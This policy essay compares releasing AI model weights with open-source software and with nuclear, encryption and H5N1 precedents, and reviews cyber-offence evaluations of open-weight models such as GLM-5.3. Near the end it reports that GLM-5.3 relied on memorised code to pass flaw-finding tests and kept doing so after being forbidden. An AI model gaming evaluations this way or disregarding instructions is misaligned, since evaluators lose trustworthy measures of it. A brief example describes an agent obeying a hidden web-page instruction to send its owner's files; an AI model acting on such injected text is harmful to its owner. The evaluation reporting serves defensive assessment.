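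A serious flaw in public code can go unreported for years, as one did in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic for much of the web. OpenSSL had four core developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. On the last day of 2011, one of the developers added a contributor's new feature without noticing a mistake in it. The mistake, later named Heartbleed, let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. About half a million secure web servers came to depend on the code, but nobody reported the flaw for more than two years. Then a Google engineer and the security company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other.

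The developers published a fix six days after the first report, in April 2014. Installing it everywhere took much longer. Many large websites installed it within days, but thieves used the flaw the day after its disclosure to take the social insurance numbers of 900 people from Canada's tax agency. More than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable in late June, and about 91,000 devices still were in 2019. In an experiment involving 150,000 machines, warning operators about the flaw raised the rate of patching by nearly 50%, so many operators apparently hadn't known about it or hadn't got round to patching.

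The xz case ended better, partly through luck. XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning trust within the project, then in February 2024 hid a backdoor in the program that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, investigated why logins on a test system had become slow and traced the delay to xz. He raised the alarm on 29 March, before the altered version had reached most Linux users.

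Freund became suspicious because the program behaved oddly, not because many people had read the code and spotted a problem. He could then trace the problem to its cause without asking anyone's permission, which would have been much harder with a closed program. However, Jia Tan got in because the project accepted work from strangers. Heartbleed and xz suggest that openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will look, but it allows an outsider who does look to find the cause, and everyone can then have the repair.

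### Reading code and reading weights

A programmer can read a file of Linux code and work out what it does, because it was written for people to read. A model's weights are billions or trillions of unlabelled numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "refuse to write malware". Reading them reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves, so people learn about it mainly by running it. They can notice that something is wrong, as Freund did, but they usually can't trace the problem to specific weights.

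Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The overuse may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders who have only the weights can do little more than guess. Publishing weights without training data is most like releasing a finished program without its source code. Apple could build the core of its Mac operating system from open-source projects because it had their source code. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody outside Meta could similarly have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3.

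Further training has since become powerful enough to weaken that argument, as the gains from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggest. Z.ai had advantages an outsider lacks, including its own data and detailed knowledge of the model. Still, a well-funded outsider could probably do more with published weights today than Nobel and colleagues expected in 2024. This makes open weights more like Linux as a basis for new products, and more useful to someone who wants to add a dangerous skill to a model.

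The way people improve Linux together is harder to reproduce with model weights. Intel and AMD each maintain the parts of Linux that support their own chips and send their changes to the main project, so every user benefits. Reviewers can check these changes because they can read the code. But when two companies fine-tune the same model, each changes huge numbers of weights at once, and nobody can reliably predict how the model will behave if the developer combines the results. Outsiders can report problems, share training data or repair the software around the model, but the developer usually has to improve the weights itself.

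Jia Tan's method also wouldn't work on open-weight models, because strangers can't edit the official weights. They can still post altered copies under their own names, and a careless user might download one.

### Fixes that some users don't want

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing software flaws tends to favour defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. They contrast this with a case from 2003, when a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in large buildings. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks all over the world by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although publishing a flaw like this in software would have been normal.

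A model's behaviour tends to be harder to repair than a bug in Linux. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists several reasons why fixes for AI models tend to be imperfect, including that developers often can't locate the source of a failure. More training may make a bad answer rarer without eliminating it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) also finds that researchers produce more work on attacking AI systems than on defending them, in fields from speech recognition to language models. Attack research is still useful because it shows developers what to repair, but they also need research on how to repair it.

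Even a good fix helps only if people replace the copies they already have. Server owners had a strong reason to patch Heartbleed, because the bug put their own servers' passwords at risk. A safety update to a model mostly protects other people, often by removing a capability. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that users who want to keep that capability have a reason not to update, and sometimes a reason not to disclose a problem they know of.

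The difference is greatest for users who intend misuse, and they matter most here. Somebody who downloaded a model to write scam messages has no reason to install an update that stops it from writing them. Five years after the Heartbleed bug, tens of thousands of devices were still vulnerable, though hardly any of their owners can have wanted that. There is no reason to expect people to install fixes more reliably when the fixes are meant to stop them from doing what they want.

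Defenders can instead try to protect the targets of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this is often difficult, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals stole money by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, since many depend on fixable software flaws.

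### What carries over from Linux

Some benefits of open source do apply to weights, most clearly outside testing. CAISI and SaferAI could examine GLM-5.2 without depending on Z.ai's goodwill, whereas a company with a closed model can choose a friendly auditor or limit what the auditor sees. Access to the weights matters most for complicated safety problems. Some dangerous behaviour appears only after someone modifies a model, so testers need to be able to modify it too.

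Testers may not need the weights to find simpler faults. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes a contest in which OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits for reports of problems with ChatGPT. It attracted more than 1,500 entries from people with only ordinary access. Few entries reported anything OpenAI's own testers hadn't seen, so having many testers doesn't guarantee new discoveries.

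Researchers can study the inner workings of a model whose weights are released, much as they can study Linux's source code. This research may eventually make weights easier to read, which would strengthen the comparison. The largest models are the hardest to study this way because few universities have the computers to run them.

Open weights are probably most like Linux in giving users independence from a single supplier. Nobody can withdraw a company's copy of Linux or of downloaded weights. Microsoft and the other signatories put much of their emphasis on this benefit, which applies even though weights are hard to read or repair.

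People can also share defensive tools. A hospital's security staff can take a filter or scanning program that another team wrote for the same open-weight model and adapt it without revealing their own data. But not every such tool is safe to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss Grover, a University of Washington model that could both write fake news and detect it. After its detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do this filtering before publishing anything.

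Much of this testing, research and tool-building would also be possible if developers gave the weights only to approved researchers, or offered them a service that allowed fine-tuning. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends such arrangements for highly capable models. But a recipient may leak the weights, and the developer decides whom to approve, which could exclude someone like Freund, who needed no one's approval to investigate xz.

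The benefits of testing also come later for published weights than for software. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, the repair goes to people who already use it, but finding a dangerous ability in published weights mostly helps developers with their next model. It doesn't make the released model safer in the hands of someone who wants to misuse it.

### Who finds a flaw first

Until recently, the claim that openness beats obscurity rested mostly on experience. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) tried to give it a theoretical basis with what they describe as the first rigorous model of the question.

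The players in this model are hackers who look for flaws in computer systems. Good hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, and bad hackers exploit it or sell it. Both kinds are equally skilled on average, but bad hackers tend to gain more, because a serious flaw can be worth far more to a criminal than the reward and reputation a good hacker earns by reporting it. Each hacker chooses a system to examine, and only closed systems cost anything to examine. The more hackers examine the same system, the smaller each one's chance of being first to find a flaw.

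Suppose there are two equally skilled hackers, one open system and one closed system, which costs 3 to examine. A flaw is worth 4 to a good hacker and 10 to a bad one. If a rival is already examining the open system, a hacker who joins in will win half the time, while a hacker who takes on the closed system will be alone there:

| | Join the rival at the open system | Examine the closed system alone |
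| --- | --- | --- |
| Good hacker | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Bad hacker | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The good hacker prefers the open system and the bad hacker prefers the closed one, so closing the system deters the person who would have reported the flaw. If examining the closed system cost 6 instead of 3, the bad hacker would get only 4 from it and would also prefer the open system. Secrecy can therefore work in this model if it raises the cost of examination enough. Park and Park think such high costs are unrealistic, given how many flaws people have found in closed systems.

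An extended version of the model has many hackers and many systems, with rewards that differ from person to person. If one hacker in five is bad, and there is one system of each type, bad hackers make up more than a fifth of the first finders in the closed system and less than a fifth in the open one. A bad hacker is also more likely to be the first finder in any closed system than in any open one, provided there are enough hackers. With very few, perhaps nobody examines the closed system.

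The minimum number of hackers can be small. Park and Park calculated cautious upper limits on it for cases with one open system, one closed system and one bad hacker in five. If good hackers' average gain is half that of bad ones, an average of 6 to 28 hackers is enough, depending on the cost of examination and how much skill matters. If it is 95%, the limit ranges from 15 to 4,303. The result therefore depends heavily on bad hackers having clearly more to gain, which seems plausible for valuable flaws.

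The result also depends on at least some good hackers being able to examine open systems for free. If everyone has to pay even a little, the proof for very large numbers of hackers may fail, although Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers. The model also leaves out what happens after somebody finds a flaw, including how long the owner takes to fix it.

### Flaws in systems and abilities in models

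Park and Park's result is a good reason to distrust secrecy as the main protection for a bank's software, but their model doesn't support using the result to defend the release of dangerous weights. In their model, it matters who finds the flaw first because a good hacker's report leads to a fix. Suppose a careful tester is the first to discover that a published AI model can help people make a biological weapon. The tester can warn everyone, but the next person to download the AI model gets the same help. That person doesn't have to find the capability first, or discover anything that the developer hasn't already announced.

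Park and Park's result concerns the openness of the systems that people attack, but model weights can be one of the tools they attack with. Their reasoning is consistent with a hospital publishing the code of its records system so that well-meaning hackers can examine it, while the developer of a model that is very good at finding flaws keeps the weights closed.

Their argument applies more directly to flaws that make a model dangerous to its own users. For instance, an AI agent might obey an instruction hidden in a web page and send its owner's files to a stranger. The owner wants that fixed, and if well-meaning hackers can't easily examine the model, criminals may well find the flaw first. But Park and Park define openness as anything that makes examination easier, including payments for reports of flaws and promises not to sue researchers, both of which a developer can offer without publishing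 the weights.

Jeffries calls the protection of closed models security through obscurity, which is partly right. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that would stay secure even if the enemy stole it, and a dangerous closed model does not meet that standard. However, his principle allows a secret key, and secret weights work much like one, because the developer's filters and bans hold only while nobody else has the weights. They make a poor key, since the owner of a cipher can replace a stolen key in minutes but no developer can make stolen weights stop working. This is a strong argument for guarding the weights better but a weak one for publishing them, because publication gives every attacker what a theft might have given to a few.

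## Why some technologies are kept from general access

Linux is only one precedent, and societies have treated other technologies very differently. Anyone may download strong encryption software, while governments guard plutonium closely. Six questions explain most of the difference:

1. **How much harm can one user do?** A technology that can kill a million people needs stricter control than one that can empty a bank account, even if far fewer people would misuse it.
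2. **How fast can defenders respond?** Programmers may fix a software flaw in days, but a vaccine can take years.
3. **Does misuse need a scarce physical input?** Officials can count and guard materials much more easily than information.
4. **Can anyone detect misuse and trace it?** If so, the threat of punishment deters some people, and the police may stop others in time.
5. **Can anyone reverse a release?** A regulator can recall a dangerous drug, but nobody can recall a published formula.
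6. **Do substitutes already exist?** Restricting one version achieves little if people can easily get another.

The answers about harm, defence and reversibility indicate how much a society would gain from restricting a technology, while those about materials, tracing and substitutes indicate whether restriction could work. Restriction can be impossible even when a technology is dangerous enough to justify it.

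### Nuclear weapons

Knowledge about nuclear weapons spread despite early efforts to contain it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research on it. The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Spies helped, but according to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Soviet project would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

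Seventy years later, only nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no terrorist group had ever had one. Treaties helped, but they relied on controlling physical materials. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) observe in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to large, state-like organisations. Bostrom advises scientists not to work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper or smaller enrichment plant would weaken the main barrier to building a bomb.

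Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but the research would not have helped either country build better shelters. Such knowledge protects a country mainly by enabling it to retaliate, which deters only enemies who fear retaliation.

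### "Easy nukes" and the vulnerable world

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In his scenario, Szilard discovers this and wants to keep it secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closes physics departments, the students will wonder what the danger is, and some will work it out. Somebody then leaks the secret, or publishes it because they think the ban is pointless. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would be hopeless. Extortionists, people seeking revenge, and a few who were just curious would destroy cities.

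Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

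A technology can be a black ball without being very easy to use. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive that. But if the same five people could spend the year making a disease that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction wouldn't help much either. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, and it might be one or thousands. Halving their number reduces it by about 0.3 powers of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each power of ten across a range of three to six, that halving removes 5 to 10% of the risk, which matches Bostrom's rough estimate.

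His general remedies are therefore drastic. States would need the ability to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack, and a global authority would need the power to make every state do this. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. This system would cost $140 per person a year, which in total is less than 1% of the world's economic output.

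Such a system would give enormous power to whoever ran it, an objection Bostrom raises himself. Surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and a world government would be a single point of failure, because nobody outside it could try an alternative. He doesn't conclude that the remedies are worth this risk, and he claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

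Supporters of open weights fear concentrated power, which gives them good reason to reject Bostrom's remedies but also a reason to avoid releasing anything close to an easy nuke. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support mass surveillance and even the imprisonment of many innocent people. A society that restricts a few dangerous tools early may therefore keep more of its freedom than one that waits for a disaster. While an attack still needs specialised equipment or materials, narrower measures are also possible, such as background checks for some laboratory staff or screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

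### Strong cryptography

Governments also restrict technologies that turn out to be mostly protective. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and limited its export. Officials feared that criminals and foreign powers would use it to hide messages from the police and intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while leaving the government a way to read them.

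Export controls on encryption software were hard to enforce because the software needs no rare material and can be copied for free. Strong programs such as PGP were already becoming available. According to Project DISCO, a technology policy site, the controls led to a weaker "export-grade" class of encryption. Ordinary foreign customers of American companies could therefore end up with worse protection, while a determined criminal could look for a strong program elsewhere.

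The US government lifted most of its restrictions on encryption exports on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses in almost every country, in most cases after a technical review. Programmers could post freely usable encryption source code online without review, as long as they told the Bureau where it was. Embargoes on seven countries remained, and exporters still needed a licence to sell many specialised products to foreign governments.

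The spread of encryption mostly helped defenders. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* credits the change of policy with preparing the way for the internet economy of the early 2000s. Criminals use encryption too, as officials predicted, and the police still complain about messages they can't read. But encrypting his own messages doesn't help a thief read anyone else's, and his victims can protect themselves with the same software.

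Encryption software is probably the best precedent for open weights, because it was also a file that governments feared and couldn't contain. Encryption was safe to release because it mainly protects its users, so it is a good precedent for models that do the same. It is a weaker precedent for a model that can break into a stranger's computer, although defenders can use such a model too.

### The H5N1 papers

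In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory got a similar result with a different experiment. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread easily from person to person.

That December, an advisory board to the US government unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave the details needed to repeat the experiments out of the two papers. The board had no legal power to enforce this. The Dutch government tried to use export controls on Fouchier's work. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the board examined revised versions of the papers and approved full publication of one unanimously and of the other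 by 12 votes to 6 (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Both appeared in full that year.

Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Opponents replied that the details would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a dangerous strain. Lewis and colleagues consider this argument largely unresolved. They also warn that a public fight over suppressing a result can itself do harm, because bad actors can learn from it which approaches experts fear most.

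US officials later moved the controls to an earlier stage, when scientists apply for money. From 2013, the health department would fund this kind of H5N1 research only if it met seven conditions, including that the new virus could also arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and it issued further rules in 2017 and 2024. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on 20 July 2026, goes further than the earlier rules. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that risks making a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*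 (2026) reports that a group of government agencies will monitor AI's use in biology, but the policy doesn't ban that use.

The dispute ended in publication, but officials decided that they should stop dangerous results before anyone produced them. The equivalent for AI would be to decide before training which abilities a model should have.

Secrecy can also backfire in biology. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Few other groups could study the toxin as a result. When other laboratories finally received samples, their tests indicated that an antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this secrecy made it harder to assess the risk and develop a treatment.

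### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more systematic way to compare such cases. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Their framework also covers whether a good defense exists, how many people would work on it, and how expensive it would be to put in place everywhere. If defenders can't develop a vaccine against a virus, for example, publishing how to make the virus loses much of its defensive value.

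A publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". A paper with a new idea mainly helps experts who nearly had the idea already, while weights mainly help those who couldn't afford to train the model. Releasing weights therefore makes the least difference to attackers who could build the model anyway, such as the hostile states that defenders of release often cite.

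Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that researchers may as well publish because somebody else soon will. They suggest researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In the earlier five-lab example, a lab that asked this and cared about harm to the public would hold back. The rule is a good basis for an industry norm, but one lab following it doesn't stop the other four.

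They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They wrote in 2020 with mainly fake text and voices in mind, so the conclusion applies less clearly to a model that finds software flaws. They also considered only security, so publishing research that makes misuse worse might still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits.

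### What happens when both sides get better tools

The balance between attack and defence can also reverse as tools improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a system with *N* hidden flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random, and defenders fix whatever they find. If neither number exceeds *N*, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is

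*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

With 100 flaws, this gives:

| Attackers find | Defenders find | Known only to attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 60 | 60 | 24 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 12 |

When attackers and defenders are both weak at finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly give attackers more to exploit. As both sides grow stronger, defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws and attackers have little left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

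A release that doubles both sides' abilities could therefore help or harm. If each side goes from finding 30 flaws to finding 60, attackers end up slightly better off, with 24 usable flaws instead of 21. If each side goes from 50 to 100, attackers have no usable flaws left. If only the defenders improve from 30 to 60, the attackers' total falls to 12, which is a good argument for giving defenders a model first.

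Attackers and defenders might also find many of the same flaws if they use similar tools, which would favour defenders. But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix each one they find, which depends on how quickly people install patches. It supports Zuckerberg's hope for secure software in the long run, but does not predict when defenders will have found most of the flaws.

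The reversal happens only if defenders can eventually cover nearly every way to attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for a warship under missile attack. Suppose each missile meets one interceptor, which stops it 90% of the time. If both sides go from 10 to 1,000, the average number of missiles that get through rises from one to 100. Defenders can't close every gap by adding more interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research. By their reasoning, whether the reversal happens there would depend on whether defenders could ever protect people against most of the diseases an attacker might choose.

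### Where model weights fit

Model weights share some features with each of the three cases:

| | Nuclear weapons | Strong cryptography | H5N1 results | Frontier model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst harm by one user | Destruction of a city | Concealment of crimes | Possibly a pandemic | Depends on the model's abilities |
| Speed of defence | Almost no defence | Immediate, since users protect themselves | Slow | Differs by field |
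| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Laboratory, materials and skill | Chips, mostly for training |
| Detection and tracing | Easier, because production is industrial | Hard | Hard | Hard on private machines |
| Reversibility | Governments can seize material | None | None | None |
| Substitutes | Few | Many | Some, including other laboratories | Often within months |

Training a frontier AI model requires scarce chips, much as building a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium, and this is one reason for export controls on chips. The comparison works only until training ends, because every additional bomb needs more uranium, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy and share. Control over chips can therefore affect who trains a frontier model, but it has much less effect on who uses the model after somebody has published the weights.

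The need for data-centre equipment still limits access somewhat, as long as the largest models can't run without it. But it is a weaker barrier than the need for plutonium in nuclear weapons, because the same machines have many innocent uses and anyone with money can rent them.

After release, weights are more like the H5N1 papers, since anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. But readers of the papers still needed the skill to carry out the experiments, while a model may supply some of that skill by answering questions and correcting mistakes. Lewis and colleagues point out that information is especially hazardous when it can replace a resource that malicious people lack.

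### One file with many abilities

The advisory board could ask the journals to remove a few details and print the rest. A developer can't do the same with a finished model. The same file may be able to teach chemistry, translate contracts, write software, find security flaws and help with dangerous biology, and some of these abilities overlap, as programming and hacking do. Lewis and colleagues found no clear line between safe and hazardous biological information, and separating the two within a model's weights is even harder.

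A single answer about substitutes can mislead for the same reason. Commey notes that one model may adequately replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network on its own. A developer might truthfully say that rivals already offer most of what its model can do, even though the remaining ability is the dangerous one.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights, compared with only hosting the model, would bring benefits of 100 from ordinary uses and 20 from better cybersecurity, but would also cause expected harm of 150 through biology. Publishing would leave the public 30 worse off, so the developer should keep the weights closed. If the developer could remove the dangerous biology capabilities while reducing the model's usefulness by 10, publishing would bring a net benefit of 110. Removing them would be better even if the expected harm were only 50, because publishing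 the complete model would then bring a net benefit of 70.

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed". Besides this third option, they can publish a weaker model, or publish the same one after defenders have had time to prepare. A developer can also ask the six questions about each ability separately and restrict only the abilities that need it, as long as those can be separated from the rest. If they can't, one sufficiently dangerous ability is enough reason to withhold all the weights, and everyone loses the benefits of publishing the other abilities.

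## Cyber misuse: attackers, defenders and the speed of patching

Cybersecurity is the area where wide access is most likely to help defenders, because most software flaws can be fixed. Whether defenders fix them in time depends on how soon attackers get equally good models and how quickly patches reach the machines that need them.

### How far open-weight models trail

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was four to seven months. It had earlier estimated six to ten months, based on internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

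Part of the estimate comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. AISI grades them by the experience a person would typically need:

| Experience needed | Number of tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| One to three years in security | 25 |
| Three to ten years | 19 |
| More than ten years | 8 |

Each model got five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

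AISI also has models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been among the leading models in cybersecurity. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may get stuck on a long task because it plans poorly, not only because it lacks hacking skill.

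The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with V4-Pro would therefore cost as much as one with Opus, but repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro rarely got far.

AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did little to tune them for the tests. It also warned that the lag did not indicate whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

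### Catching up with Mythos

That jump was mostly in exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded much more often.

In early July, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was still well behind Mythos Preview. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which scores models on how much control they gain by exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, they scored 39% and 66%.

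AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 later that month. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison, but it never gained full control of the program. The leading closed models gained full control for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading closed models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

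GLM-5.3 then closed most of the gap in exploitation. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview and found that GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference is small enough to be chance. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

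Broader measures show a longer lag. The research organisation Epoch AI combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index, described in its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on this index. Axios, however, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, so it showed no lag on that skill. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

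Half a year is a reasonable overall estimate of the lag for late 2026, but defenders can't count on that long for every skill. A developer that trains a model specifically for security work may catch up on some skills much sooner.

### A test that nearly missed the danger

On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had compared GLM-5.2 with two Claude models. It then tested GLM-5.3 the same way on ExploitBench, and the new model scored 0.61 out of 16, worse than GLM-5.2.

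As 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) recounts, the institute looked through the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything for scoring. The software around the model was mishandling its reasoning. The institute corrected three settings and ran both GLM models again:

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at the middle level or above |
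| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The corrected score was almost 14 times the original. If the institute had trusted its first result, it would have reassured people about a model that outperformed Opus 4.8. Estimates from Z.ai (8.7 points) and CAISI (about 9.8) support the corrected figure, though CAISI counted the best of three tries at each task. The institute warns that failing to observe an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because attackers can change the tools and instructions.

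The 41 tasks would have cost about $679 at advertised prices, or less than $17 each, so price is unlikely to deter anyone who wants to try this.

### What the scores leave out

High scores can also exaggerate the danger. The institute tested V8 on its own, but in a real browser an attacker would have to defeat other protections as well. The flaws were public, so the model might have seen them, or even their solutions, during training.

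The security company Irregular found strong signs of such memorisation when it inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model drew on remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This may have made the flaws easier to spot, since the model could compare the altered program with the original. In another test, the model kept reproducing remembered code after Irregular had forbidden it to do so. An attacker can exploit a flaw just as well with remembered code, but a model that depends on memory will do worse on a program it has never seen.

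Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 thirteen longer attack scenarios that drew on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular saw a similar progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

The largest omission is active defenders. AISI and CAISI point out that their simulated network has none, that it also lacks defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route through the network existed.

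Alarms could matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose a model can complete all 32 steps if nobody interferes, but each step might set off an alarm that ends the attack. If the chance of an alarm is 2% at each step, the attack succeeds about 52% of the time. If it is 10%, the attack succeeds only 3% of the time. Even if an attacker needs just one opening to get in, they may then have to avoid notice at every step. This helps a well-monitored bank more than a small firm with no monitoring, whose network is much more like the simulated one.

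### From discovery to repair

AI has speeded up the discovery of flaws more clearly than any of the later steps, from confirming a report to installing the repair.

Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, SC Media reports. It rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity, and some had been there for around 40 years. Attackers could have found these flaws too, so finding them first is a real benefit. But the average project gets nine reports at once. If each flaw takes a developer two days to check and repair, that is 18 days of work. A large company would hardly notice this, but it might overwhelm a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings.

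Defenders have one advantage in the early steps. Epoch AI points out that an attacker must find a flaw and then exploit it, whereas the program's owner can repair suspicious code without proving that an attack would work. A model that is good at finding and fixing flaws but poor at exploiting them, as Anthropic described Opus 4.6, is therefore much more useful to defenders than to attackers. GLM-5.2 was at roughly that level when Z.ai released it, but GLM-5.3 was not.

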